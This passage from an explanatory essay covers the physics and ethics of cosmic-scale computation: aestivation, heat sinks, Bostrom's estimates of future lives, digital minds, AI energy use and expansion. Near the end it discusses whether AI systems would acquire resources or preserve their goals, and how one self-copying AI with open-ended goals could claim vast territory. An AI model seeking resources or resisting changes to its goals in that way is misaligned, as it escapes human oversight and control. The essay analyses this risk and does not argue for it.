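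Sandberg and Ćirković made a similar argument in a Q&A on the web page *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*. They say that no natural pools of negentropy are known, and that making one takes work that depends on temperature. They grant that if such natural pools existed, aestivation would be pointless, since civilizations would already be dumping their entropy there. In Universe Today's *Maybe the Aliens Aren't Hiding, they're Sleeping*, Sandberg recommends waiting "unless there is some magical energy source or entropy sink".

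Bennett and his co-authors have the stronger case here. Any two bodies at different temperatures can serve as the sink, such as a hot star near a cold planet. The sink doesn't need to be magical or look like blank memory.

Practical limits still restrict how fast a civilization could use these sinks. An Earth mass of rock absorbing the Sun's whole output would warm by one degree every 13 seconds. A civilization that runs on an entire star therefore has to release most of its heat into the sky, although most of that energy would have escaped there anyway.

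Hanson presented the rebuttal in *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He wrote that a civilization can use the negentropy around it at any time "without any penalty for early withdrawal". One reader objected that some heat always leaks, so erasing bits into a warm reservoir is permanent in practice and gives up the benefit of a colder sky. One of the paper's authors replied that "reversible" has a technical meaning in thermodynamics, and repeated the paper's conclusion.

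That answer is correct for an ideal reservoir, but the reader was right that heat and fuel differ. Frozen hydrogen keeps its nuclear energy even at the temperature of the sky. A one-kilogram rock at 300 K radiates about 11 watts, and at that rate it would lose its heat in about six hours. Keeping the heat for 1.4 trillion years would take insulation that cuts the loss by a factor of 2 × 10¹⁵. A larger body loses heat more slowly for its mass, but even an Earth-sized ball of rock would need its losses cut by a factor of seven million.

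A civilization with imperfect insulation would therefore do best to save its cold fuel and run on energy that is escaping anyway. The same reader noted that negentropy tends to decrease on its own, so a civilization has reason to do some work to preserve it before going to sleep.

Later discussions haven't settled the question. In the LessWrong thread *In physical eschatology is aestivation a sound strategy*, one respondent defers to Bennett on the thermodynamics and adds that a future AI might need its results early to influence what happens to the universe. Garrett says the case for aestivation is disputed, but that his own search for cold computers doesn't depend on it because even a sleeping civilization would need working equipment to monitor and maintain its property.

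### Cold places that already exist

A civilization can also find colder surroundings by moving farther from its star. Garrett calculates that a body 100 AU from a star like the Sun settles at 28 K, and one at 550 AU settles at 12 K. A computer at 10 K can erase thirty times as many bits per joule as one at 300 K. In the disc of the Galaxy, moving outwards stops helping at about 3.5 to 4 K, because starlight warms everything there.

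A civilization that waits also faces the problem of starlight, which at its present level would keep an unshielded computer in the Galaxy's disc above 3 K even after the background radiation had faded. By Garrett's formula for the temperature of a body in starlight, a computer moved ten million light years away from a galaxy with 30 billion times the Sun's output would still be at about 0.15 K. The civilization would have to shield its computer extremely well, put out the stars, or wait about 10¹⁴ years for them to burn out. That wait is about seventy times as long as the wait for the background to cool, but far shorter than the lower limits on the proton's lifetime.

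A black hole is a much colder heat sink than the sky, and a civilization could use one without waiting. Gurses (2026), in *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*, points out that a radiator can lose heat to the sky only while it is warmer than the sky, so a civilization could do better only with a different kind of sink, such as a black hole. A black hole of a billion solar masses has a temperature of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ K, and Sandberg and colleagues calculate that it will stay colder than the cosmic background for 520 billion years. In principle, a joule of heat released into that black hole today could support 4 × 10¹⁶ times as many erasures as a joule released into the sky.

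However, a black hole can't quickly absorb heat emitted at very low temperatures. A shell around this one at a thousandth of a kelvin could send only about 40 megawatts into it, roughly the output of a small power station. At that temperature, each joule would erase 2,700 times as many bits as at today's background temperature. The shell would also need shielding from the much warmer radiation outside. Sandberg and Ćirković acknowledge in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that black holes could serve as heat sinks, but reply that the background will eventually be colder. The universe's eventual minimum temperature would be about 2 × 10¹³ times lower than the hole's own.

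### What remains of the case for patience

Working slowly saves negentropy in any era. In an appendix, Bennett and colleagues object that the argument for aestivation counts the negentropy used for error correction but not the negentropy lost to friction. Balancing the two is a reason to run a reversible computer slowly, but not to start it late. Hanson argues in a post that a civilization should begin as soon as it can, because with a fixed deadline and a fixed number of processors, a late start leaves less time for each step.

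A cold computer also makes fewer errors. The chance that heat pushes a bit over an energy barrier E_b is proportional to e^(−E_b/kT). For a barrier 50 times as large as kT at 2.7 K, this factor is 2 × 10⁻²². Halving the temperature reduces it to 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Sandberg and colleagues wrote that cooling part of a system always dissipates energy, but Bennett and colleagues replied that a civilization can get back the negentropy it uses. For example, suppose two rocks at 300 K each have a heat capacity of 800 joules per kelvin. Pumping heat from one to the other until they are at 200 K and 450 K takes 40,000 joules, and running the pump backwards returns all of it. A real computer would leak heat into its cold parts, and removing that heat would use up negentropy continuously. Either a colder sky or better insulation would reduce the leak.

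The best argument for waiting concerns matter that has already reached a uniform temperature. Once the sky has cooled to its minimum temperature, a rock at a uniform 300 K could support about 10³⁰ times as many erasures as it could under today's sky. Bennett and colleagues compare releasing such heat into the sky too early to eating seed corn. They also suggest that a civilization could convert most of its mass into dark matter for storage, because dark matter barely exchanges energy or entropy with anything, and convert it back when needed. Nobody knows whether that is possible.

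### Problems with extreme cold

Both sides treat the background radiation as a bath that can absorb any amount of heat, but its photons are thinning out. There are now about 411 in each cubic centimetre, and their density is proportional to the cube of the temperature. At 10⁻⁸ K, there would be an average of one photon in a cube about 370 kilometres wide. At the floor, the entire region inside the horizon would contain, on average, about a hundredth of one photon from the original background. Bennett and colleagues warn that a finite volume has only a finite number of photon states, which could invalidate both the case for waiting and their own reply. In response to a related worry, Sandberg and colleagues point out that horizon radiation never thins out, so a computer never completely loses thermal contact with its surroundings. But that radiation has wavelengths longer than the distance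 to the horizon, and no one has shown how a machine could use it as a heat sink.

The calculation also assumes that photons have no mass. According to Bennett and colleagues, experiments show only that the mass is below 10⁻¹⁸ electronvolts. A photon just under that limit would stop carrying heat effectively at around 10⁻¹⁴ K. To carry heat at the floor temperature, photons would have to be lighter than about 10⁻³⁴ electronvolts. There is no evidence that photons have any mass, but no experiment has come close to testing for one that small.

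Ordinary thermodynamics also ignores the gaps between a real object's energy levels, as one of the rebuttal's authors acknowledged in the discussion under Hanson's post. If vibrations carry the heat in a solid bar, the bar has to be long enough for its slowest vibration to have an energy of about kT or less. If sound travels through it at five kilometres a second, the bar must be about 12 metres long at 10⁻⁸ K and almost five million light years long at the floor temperature. Waiting for 10⁻⁸ K and a gain of a few hundred million times therefore looks far more plausible than waiting for the full factor of 10³⁰, though it still requires matter to last for more than 10⁴⁴ years.

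## How much value could that computation hold?

Bit erasures matter to a civilization only if they support something it values. Writers on the long-term future usually convert them into human lives by dividing the computation available by the amount one mind needs. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known estimates, first in a paper and then in a book.

### From stars to lives

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many potential lives are lost by delaying settlement of the Virgo Supercluster, which includes the Milky Way. He multiplied its 10¹³ stars by 10⁴² operations a second per star, then divided by the 10¹⁷ operations a second he assumed for a human brain. By this estimate, the supercluster could run about 10³⁸ minds at once. If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay loses 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ a second. For readers who doubt that computers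 can have minds, he also calculated the loss assuming ten billion biological humans around each star, and got more than 10¹³ lives a second.

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom extended the sum to every star a civilization could reach at 99 percent of the speed of light, for as long as those stars shine. *Superintelligence 8*, a guide to one of the book's chapters, gives the totals as at least 10⁸⁵ operations and 10⁵⁸ lives.

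| Input | 2003 paper | 2014 book |
|---|---|---|
| Stars | 10¹³ | 2 × 10²⁰ |
| Power per star | Not given | 10²⁶ W |
| Operations per joule (implied) | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 3 × 10²⁰ |
| Operations per second per star | 10⁴² | 10⁴⁷ |
| Operations per second for one brain | 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁸ |
| Time counted | 100 years | 10¹⁸ seconds |
| Lives of 100 years | 10³⁸ | 10⁵⁸ |

If each computer uses the Sun's full output, the earlier implied efficiency is close to what Epoch AI's researchers expect ordinary silicon chips to reach eventually, and the later one is close to the Landauer limit at room temperature.

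Two assumptions make the book's total high. The first is that every star emits as much power as the Sun for about 30 billion years, roughly three times as long as the Sun will shine. The second is that each bit erasure counts as a complete operation, whereas estimates for the brain usually count arithmetic on long numbers. Multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers on a conventional chip takes more than 3,000 erasures, based on the same kind of gate count used earlier for AI chips.

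### How far each input moves the answer

The figure for the brain is the least certain of Bostrom's inputs. *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, another of his papers, gives an estimate of 10¹⁴ operations per second, scaled up from a well-understood piece of the retina, and an estimate of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷, based on the number of synapses and how often they fire.

For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared several estimation methods. He finds it plausible that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ floating-point operations per second would be enough to match the brain's performance, and more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be. He thinks there is less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10²¹ are needed.

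One of Carlsmith's methods uses the Landauer limit to bound the computation needed to model the brain. The brain runs on about 20 watts at 310 K, so it can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If each operation in the model corresponds to at least one erasure in the brain, the model needs no more than that many operations a second. Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive. In a blog post, Tim Dettmers puts the requirement at 10²¹ operations a second and calls even that an underestimate. *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near* replies to his post and treats the question as open.

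A life of 100 years lasts about 3.2 × 10⁹ seconds. At 10¹³ operations a second per mind, Bostrom's 10⁸⁵ operations would support 3 × 10⁶² lives, and at 10¹⁷ they would support 3 × 10⁵⁸. If each operation takes 3,000 erasures, these totals fall to 10⁵⁹ and 10⁵⁵ lives. Bostrom's estimate of 10⁵⁸ lives falls between them, partly because he assumed more operations a second for the brain and fewer erasures per operation.

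The next table shows how much the total changes if one input moves from an unfavourable value to a favourable one.

| Input | Unfavourable | Favourable | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stars reached | 10¹³ | 2 × 10²⁰ | 7 |
| Share of a star's mass released as energy | 0.07% (starlight) | 42% (fast-spinning black hole) | 3 |
| Operations per second for one mind | 10¹⁷ | 10¹³ | 4 |
| The same, with the extreme estimate | 10²¹ | 10¹³ | 8 |
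| Erasures per logic step | 1 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ (reversible, with rare errors) | 13 |
| Temperature of the heat bath | 300 K | 10⁻⁸ K | 10 |
| The same, at the de Sitter floor | 300 K | 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K | 32 |

Reversible computing and a colder sky therefore matter far more than anything neuroscientists could discover about the brain. A civilization could multiply all these gains together only if it had enough hardware and time to carry out the extra operations. The Earth-mass shell around the Sun, for example, could perform only about 700 times as many operations per second by computing reversibly.

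Bostrom's totals describe what is possible. In *How many lives does the future hold?*, Newberry (2021) tried to estimate how many lives to expect, weighting several scenarios by their probability. If humanity stays on Earth for a million years with 11 billion people per century, about 10¹⁴ more people will live. Settling the Solar System raises this to 10²⁷, and settling the reachable universe to 10⁴⁵, or 10⁵⁴ with digital people. Newberry assumes that each digital person uses 20 watts, like a human brain, while Bostrom's would use about three milliwatts at the Landauer limit.

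Newberry's overall estimate is 10³⁰ lives. That is hard to reconcile with his own scenarios, since even a one-in-a-billion chance of settling the reachable universe would contribute 10³⁶ lives. He also describes a sceptic who rules out settling other stars, puts the chance of settling the Solar System at one in 10,000, and expects only a trillionth of all resources to go to digital people. He reports 10²⁸ lives for this sceptic, but multiplying the inputs gives about 10²³. An expected number of lives depends almost entirely on the probability assigned to the largest scenario, and nobody has a good way to measure that probability.

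### Can a computer have experiences?

The largest totals depend on the assumption that a computer running the right program is conscious. Carlsmith's estimates of the brain's computing power don't show this, because he asked only what a machine would need to perform the same tasks as the brain. According to *Digital Minds*, a post on research priorities, some philosophers' theories, including those of Ned Block and Peter Godfrey-Smith, imply that digital minds are impossible. Others, such as those of Michael Tye and David Chalmers, suggest that they are possible, and many leave the question open.

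*Futures with Digital Minds* reports an early 2025 survey of 67 experts, whose median estimate was a 90 percent chance that digital minds are possible in principle. The group gave a 65 percent chance that someone will create one by 2100. Some respondents specialize in digital minds and may be more likely than other philosophers and scientists to think such minds possible. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller 2026) instead counts AI systems with observable traits such as agency and personality. This gives a count of candidates for moral concern, all of which could turn out to have no experiences.

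If only biological minds are conscious, Bostrom's total falls from 10⁵⁸ lives to about 10³⁵. The lower figure assumes that a tenth of the stars have a habitable planet, each supporting a billion people for a billion years. Building rotating habitats in space instead of relying on planets could raise it to about 10⁴³. Whether digital minds can be conscious therefore changes the total by 15 to 23 orders of magnitude. But a 10 percent chance that they cannot be conscious lowers the expected total by only 10 percent.

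A human life may also be the wrong unit. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) discusses digital minds that could have much stronger claims to resources than any human. If some minds could get far more well-being out of each operation, counting human lives would underestimate the possible value. A reader in the 2026 LessWrong thread *Nick Bostrom how big is the cosmic endowment* suggested that a society might instead consist of swarms, with no clear individuals to count.

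### Does a second copy add anything?

A computer can run the same life many times, and philosophers disagree about whether the second run adds value. In *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson imagines a machine that simulates a brain three times and takes a majority vote to guard against errors. This method of error correction cuts the number of lives to a third if the three runs create only one mind, but doesn't reduce it if they create three.

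Whether exact copies of a life count separately makes little difference to the computing budget. A civilization could avoid running the same life twice by varying a few hundred details between simulations, since 193 bits are enough to give each of 10⁵⁸ lives a different label (2¹⁹³ is about 10⁵⁸). With 10³⁰ times as many lives, it would need 293 bits.

Near-copies are harder to assess. Two lives that differ only in the colour of a front door are distinct, but someone who values variety probably wouldn't think the second adds as much value as the first. On that view, value depends on how many importantly different lives are possible, and no one knows how to count those.

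### A mind run forwards and then undone

Suppose a machine simulates a person's day and then uncomputes it, running the program backwards until its memory is blank. Aaronson asks whether the person has the same experiences a second time, has them in some time-reversed form, or never has any, since the procedure leaves everything as it was. In *[LINK] Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, a post introducing his talk, he asks whether torture happened if somebody "untortures" the victim in this way.

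If the forward and backward runs both count, every step of the simulation contributes to somebody's experience, but if only the forward run counts, at least half the machine's steps have no value in themselves. Losing half matters little, because reversible computing could multiply the number of steps by more than 10¹³.

If a simulated life doesn't count once it has been undone, the civilization can't undo the lives it simulates. It could still uncompute the arithmetic inside each step of the simulation without undoing the person's experiences. In principle, it would then have to erase only the information that the simulated person and their surroundings lose from one moment to the next. If that came to a billion bits a second, it would be a billionth of the number erased if each of the 10¹⁸ operations a second in Bostrom's estimate erased one bit. But the machine would need a way to work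 out each old state from the new one and a short record, which may be very slow.

#### Aaronson's suggestion

Aaronson suggests that consciousness may require irreversible processes. On this view, a conscious system must keep amplifying microscopic fluctuations into lasting records that others could copy. This involves decoherence, in which a quantum system spreads information about its state into its surroundings until nobody can recover it. A perfectly reversible simulation would do none of this, so it would have no experiences whether it ran forward or backward.

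He does not claim to know this is true, and he presented the talk as entertainment. He says he has no argument from first principles that he finds convincing. The idea appeals because one condition would resolve several puzzles at once. For example, someone could simulate a brain entirely on encrypted data and hide the only key in another galaxy. Most people hesitate to call such a computer conscious, since it seems to be shuffling meaningless symbols.

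If Aaronson is right, energy would limit the amount of experience even for a civilization with perfect reversible hardware. The limit would depend on how many bits each second of experience has to make irreversible, which he does not specify. The table applies three possible values for this number to a budget of 10⁸⁵ erasures.

| Irreversible bits per second of experience | Lives of 100 years |
|---|---|
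| 10⁹, an arbitrary low figure | 3 × 10⁶⁶ |
| 10¹⁸, one for each operation in Bostrom's estimate | 3 × 10⁵⁷ |
| 10²³, Dyson's figure for a whole human body | 3 × 10⁵² |

A stricter reading of Aaronson's test would exclude digital lives altogether. He distinguishes brains, which may be impossible to copy exactly, from devices whose behaviour, apart from ordinary random noise, an outsider can predict from a clean digital description. Any normal computer program has such a description, so a mind running on a conventional chip would also fail the test, however many bits the chip erased.

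One objection to requiring irreversibility is that it makes consciousness depend on events outside the mind. Suppose a simulated person's records leave the computer as light, and a distant mirror might send the light back so that the machine can undo everything. The person behaves the same way at noon with or without the mirror. But if consciousness requires irreversibility, whether they were conscious at noon depends on what later happens to the light. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, light that crosses the horizon can never return, so the computation is clearly irreversible in that case. That still doesn't explain why the person's experience should depend on where the light goes.

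It is also unclear which irreversible events would count. Error correction is irreversible even in a reversible computer. Aaronson requires the irreversible process to be an intrinsic part of the system's operation, which seems to exclude error correction. But a defender of digital minds could reply that much of the heat from a human brain is equally incidental to thought. Aaronson's proposal deserves some weight because it would change the budget so much, but there is currently no evidence for it beyond its usefulness in handling thought experiments.

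### How theories of value respond to more resources

Suppose a civilization could support 10⁵⁸ good lives by using its resources now, or 10⁸⁸ by waiting for a colder universe. Whether the factor of 10³⁰ matters depends on how value grows with the number of lives. The last column of the table gives the minimum chance of success that would make waiting worthwhile if failure left nothing.

| Theory | Value of 10⁸⁸ lives compared with 10⁵⁸ | When the gamble is worth taking |
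|---|---|---|
| Total: every good life adds the same amount | 10³⁰ times as much | Chance above 10⁻³⁰ |
| Average: only the average quality of lives counts | The same | Only if success is virtually certain |
| Diminishing: value grows as the logarithm of the number | 52% more | Chance above 66% |
| Bounded: value is N/(N + 10²⁰) | More by one part in 10³⁸ | Only if the chance of failure is below 10⁻³⁸ |
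| Suffering outweighs happiness, and a fixed share of lives is bad | 10³⁰ times worse | Chance below 10⁻³⁰ |

The bounded formula, in which N is the number of lives, is only an example. It reaches half its maximum value at 10²⁰ lives, so almost nothing remains to gain by 10⁵⁸ lives. An average utilitarian could still want more resources if those resources made each life longer or better.

On the suffering-focused view, a larger future is dangerous unless bad lives become correspondingly rarer. If one life in 10²⁰ is terrible, 10⁵⁸ lives would include 10³⁸ terrible ones, and the colder universe would contain 10⁶⁸ terrible lives. Someone who holds this view has much more reason to care about the share of bad lives than about the civilization's efficiency.

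Bostrom argues that the case for using cosmic resources holds for people who value friendship, beauty or noble character as well as for strict utilitarians, provided that a person's flourishing doesn't count for less because many others flourish or because it comes later. He adds that only a significant part of the good needs to meet these conditions. For example, suppose that 99 percent of the value of 10⁵⁸ lives comes from variety that more lives can't increase, and 1 percent grows in proportion to their number. Multiplying the lives by 10³⁰ still multiplies the total value by 10²⁸. This assumes that the two parts add together. If more lives are worth little without more variety, the lack of variety still limits the total value.

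Many ordinary goals have strongly diminishing returns, and a very rich society could nearly satisfy many of them with a small fraction of its wealth. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, calculate that if the world economy grew 50- to 75-fold, 5 percent of it could give everyone an income of $40,000 a year. In the bounded example, 10²⁹ lives give all but a billionth of the possible value and would use only 10⁻²⁹ of the resources needed for 10⁵⁸ lives.

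The value of a cosmic future to people alive today is less clear. Some philosophers hold that adding happy people is not good in itself, and that what matters is how things go for people who exist or will exist anyway. Bostrom observes that more money adds little to people's well-being once they have enough, but he thinks more resources might keep helping if people could use them to extend their lives and enlarge their minds. In that case, 10³⁰ times as much computation could be enormously valuable even if adding happy people is not good in itself.

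Some goals depend on matter or distance more than on energy. A civilization that wants to preserve knowledge, for example, could perform more erasures under a colder sky, but it wouldn't gain any atoms for storing the results. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a 10⁴³-kilogram supercluster could hold about 10⁶⁹ bits in practice. If every life had to leave a permanent record of 10¹⁰ bits, a little over a gigabyte, the supercluster would run out of storage after 10⁵⁹ lives, however little energy each life used.

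Contact between distant communities is also possible only for a limited time. When a typical cluster becomes isolated, the background radiation will be only about a thousand times colder than today. A civilization that valued conversation between clusters could therefore gain a factor of about 1,000 in computation by waiting until just before then, but it would lose that conversation if it waited for the remaining factor of 10²⁷. A civilization that valued contact only within its own cluster could wait much longer.

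### Infinite value

Bostrom's 2003 paper sets aside the possibility that our actions affect infinitely many people. But cosmology suggests that the universe may be infinite, as Bostrom notes in his later paper *Infinite Ethics*. An infinite universe could already contain infinitely many happy and unhappy lives. Adding 10⁵⁸ happy ones would leave both totals infinite, so the addition wouldn't count as an improvement under a theory that ranks outcomes by their totals.

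One response is to compare only the lives that an action changes. That works if an action affects a finite number of people, which the limits on travel and communication seem to guarantee in a universe with a cosmological constant. It fails if Dyson's plan is possible. A civilization could then choose between one happy moment for every unhappy one, forever, and a million for every unhappy one. Both choices produce infinite happiness and infinite suffering, although the second seems far better. Any chance that Dyson's plan succeeds would also have infinite expected value, making every finite estimate in the tables above irrelevant.

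### Should such large numbers guide decisions?

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that common calculations greatly exaggerate the value of reducing extinction risk. They often treat an action as if it lowered the risk over the whole future, when it may do so only for a limited period. They also ignore the other risks that remain afterwards and how populations grow or shrink. This last mistake applies to most of the estimates above, which assume that people will fill whatever space physics allows.

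The remaining risks matter especially for a plan that takes 1.4 trillion years. If the chance of extinction were a constant one in 200 million per century, a civilization would have about a 10⁻³⁰ chance of lasting that long, which would cancel the gain from waiting. Sandberg and colleagues expect mature civilizations to have reduced their risks to a minimum. Independent settlements would help too, because one disaster would rarely destroy them all. But that minimum would have to be far below any risk that people have ever measured for a society.

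Another reader in the LessWrong thread compared us to a medieval monk who receives a true prophecy about the year 2000. Even if the monk believed it, he would have little idea what to do for the people it described. The comparison casts doubt on whether anyone can predict how a particular action would change the future, though it doesn't show that the future will be small or unimportant.

The difficulty is greatest when someone multiplies a vast number by a tiny probability. A total utilitarian who maximizes expected value should prefer a 10⁻⁴⁵ chance of securing 10⁵⁸ lives to saving eight billion people for certain, because the expected number of lives is 10¹³. If the chance is actually 10⁻⁶⁰, the expected number is one hundredth of a life, and saving the eight billion is clearly better. No evidence anyone could gather would distinguish the two probabilities.

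## What would a civilization run by AI have reason to do with its resources?

Forecasts of AI's energy use over the next few years rest on much better evidence than guesses about the far future. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts. Their use grew 17 percent from the year before, and use by centres built for AI grew 50 percent. IANS's *Data center electricity demand to grow nearly 26 pc globally in 2026* (2026) gives a different estimate, 447 terawatt-hours in 2025 rising to 565 in 2026. The IEA expects 950 terawatt-hours by 2030, or roughly 1,000 according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

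AI's energy use is growing even though the energy needed for a given task has been falling at least tenfold a year. This is because more people use AI, and they use it for harder work. Reasoning and agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as a simple text answer. But 1,000 terawatt-hours a year averages about 0.11 terawatts, or about 0.6 percent of the 20 terawatts that humanity uses, counting losses at power stations.

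Some companies want to put data centres in orbit, where sunlight is continuous. In November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) allowed SpaceX to launch a million data-centre satellites. SpaceX must launch one satellite by 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035 and all of them by 2040 (Smith, *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*, 2026). SpaceX's application calls the plan a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that can use the whole output of its star (quoted in FCC, *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers*, 2026).

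Orbital data centres would be a very small step towards using the Sun's full output. *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that SpaceX's first satellite design produces 150 kilowatts, and calls the economics unproven. Each satellite would need about 330 square metres of radiating surface at 300 K. A million of them would supply 150 gigawatts, nearly three times what all data centres used in 2025 but only 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ of the Sun's output.

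Space Connect reports that SpaceX also describes a path to adding a terawatt of computing power every year. At the company's figure of 100 kilowatts per tonne, that means launching ten million tonnes a year, almost six times what a rocket carrying 200 tonnes every hour could deliver. Even at a terawatt a year, matching the Sun's power output would take 380 trillion years, and getting there sooner requires machines that build more machines.

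### How fast could an automated economy grow?

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates how fast such machines could multiply. He assumes AI can do all the cognitive work people do, and argues that it could then run robots too. Economies grow slowly today because a new factory is of little use without people to staff it, and nobody can manufacture people. Once robots do the work, an economy can manufacture its workers too.

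Binder uses a method of John von Neumann's to calculate the fastest growth possible from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. In a simple example with one industry, machines worth $100 produce $160 of goods a year, and materials and repairs use up $90 of that. If the owners continuously turn the remaining $70 into more machines, the stock doubles in about a year. Binder does this calculation for 402 industries at once, using American data from 2017 and adding the cost of robots and chips.

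Binder finds that physical output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years once construction time is included. If half the output went to consumers, doubling would take 20 months. The price of robots hardly matters, because a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of $30-an-hour labour pays for itself in six weeks. Growth would start more slowly, because few robots exist today. He expects electricity generation to take about four years to double, then two more to double again.

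Official forecasts are very different. The IEA expects world electricity use to nearly double by 2050, according to Industrial Info Resources' *IEA Report*, and calculates that economic growth due to AI would raise total energy demand in 2035 by only 1 to 4 percent. But the IEA models higher productivity, mostly in office work, whereas Binder asks what happens once machines have replaced all human labour.

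Binder's result therefore depends on a condition that AI has not yet met. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's interview with him, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum seems right that his analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. The tables are good evidence that materials and machine tools would not keep growth down near today's rate. Mining is only about 1 percent of output, and replacing fossil fuels with solar and nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time to about two years. But the tables can't show whether governments would allow growth that fast.

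### How many doublings are left?

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which eventually becomes a problem on Earth. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 3.7 watts per square metre, which climate scientists expect to warm the planet by about 3 °C. Waste heat would have a similar effect if it reached 1.9 × 10¹⁵ watts. Solar panels on the ground could supply more power than this for the same warming, because they mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway, but they could not collect more than the 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts that the planet absorbs.

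| Level of energy use | Power | Doublings from 20 terawatts | Time at 3% a year | Time at 100% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat warms the Earth by about 3 °C | 1.9 × 10¹⁵ W | 6.6 | 150 years | 7 years |
| All the sunlight the Earth absorbs | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ W | 12.6 | 290 years | 13 years |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ W | 44 | 1,000 years | 44 years |

If any of these powers is off by a factor of two, the number of doublings changes by only one, so the growth rate matters far more. Even 3 percent a year is fast for total energy use. Electricity use grew 3 percent in 2025, about 2.3 times as fast as total energy demand, according to Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026). Total demand therefore grew about 1.3 percent, and at this rate the three levels are roughly 350, 670 and 2,400 years away.

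If all energy use followed Binder's schedule for electricity and then doubled every year, waste heat would reach the 3 °C level in about 11 years. An economy growing that fast would have a strong reason to move its industry off Earth within a couple of decades.

Exponential growth has to stop soon after a civilization has captured its star. The nearest other star is four light years away, and even if a civilization spreads at the speed of light, the volume of its territory grows only as the cube of time. After a thousand years, its territory is growing by 0.3 percent a year. A civilization used to doubling its resources annually would have to decide whether such slow growth was worth pursuing.

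### Expand or stay

Expansion would take little energy compared with the resources it could bring in. On the earlier figures, a few thousand years of sunlight would be enough to send even heavy probes to every reachable galaxy, and about 10²⁰ solar masses of usable matter lie within range. Whether a civilization wants that matter depends on whether having more resources would let it achieve more of what it values.

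If every extra happy mind or proved theorem counts as much as the last, settling the reachable universe is worth about 10²⁰ times as much as staying at one star. A satiable goal, by contrast, is one that a limited amount of resources can almost fully achieve. An example is the bounded formula from the previous section, where value is N/(N + 10²⁰) for N lives. By Bostrom's estimate, a single star could support 5 × 10³⁷ lives, which would achieve all but two parts in 10¹⁸ of the possible value. If sending out probes carried even a one-in-a-billion risk of starting a disastrous war, a civilization with this goal would do better to stay at its own star.

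Satiable goals can still justify some expansion. A civilization with one star could lose everything in a single disaster, so settling around a few dozen other stars would be a good safeguard. It might also expand to stop a rival from claiming everything nearby. Neither reason justifies expanding to 10²⁰ stars, unless the civilization cares about even the smallest chance that its goal will fail.

Sandberg and colleagues assume that more resources help with nearly all goals, except those that need contact between distant settlements. Writers on AI risk often make a similar assumption about AI systems, that matter and energy will be useful for whatever goals a system has.

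One objection is that resources can be useful to an AI system without being worth the trouble of acquiring. A system whose goal is to answer a question by Friday has little use for another galaxy. Developers also don't choose goals at random. They train systems to complete tasks within limits, and a system can learn rules, such as never taking what belongs to others, as well as goals to maximize. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to study agents with randomly chosen desires. He found that even these agents would lean towards keeping their desires, leaving less to chance and having more choices later, but he found no general lean towards acquiring resources.

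These objections make it doubtful that a typical AI system would want to fill the universe. They are less reassuring about a large population of systems, because those content with a little leave the rest for any that want more. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, quotes the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman, who expected long-lived civilizations to be peaceful and slow to expand but conceded that this restraint would have to hold "with very high precision" for every state and every individual. The same applies to AI, because a single system with open-ended goals and the means to copy itself could settle the territory that a million satisfied ones ignored, unless they stopped it.

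### Spend or save

A given amount of stored energy can power more computation when the sky is colder, but a civilization can use much of the negentropy around it now without losing anything later. Bennett and colleagues argue that saving makes sense only once the civilization controls all the matter it can reach and has let it settle to one temperature. Even a civilization that plans to wait has a reason to expand first, since stars it hasn't reached will go on wasting their fuel.

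Bennett and colleagues extend this reason to matter that seems to have no usable energy left. A rock at 2.7 K, the current temperature of the sky, can't power anything now because no heat flows between it and its surroundings. But the sky cools as the universe expands, so an insulated rock will eventually be warmer than the sky and able to run an engine. The rock holds little heat at that temperature, but a civilization could also use it immediately as wall material for the radiation-trapping containers described earlier. Bennett and colleagues conclude that the sky's falling temperature is an extra incentive to take control of as much of the universe as possible.

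How long a civilization will save its resources depends on its discount rate, which is how much less it values a benefit for each year of delay. Waiting 1.4 trillion years for 10³⁰ times as many erasures is worthwhile only if that rate is below about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ a year. At 1 percent a year, a gain of that size would justify waiting at most about 7,000 years.

Discounting weakens the case for expansion too. Suppose a civilization spreads at almost the speed of light, discounts at 1 percent a year, and finds stars everywhere as densely packed as they are near the Sun. The present value of all the stars it could ever reach is then

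∫ 4πr²n e^(−0.01r) dr = 8πn / 0.01³,

where r is distance in light years and n is about 0.004 stars per cubic light year. This comes to about 100,000 stars. An ordinary human level of impatience would make everything beyond a small part of the Milky Way almost worthless.

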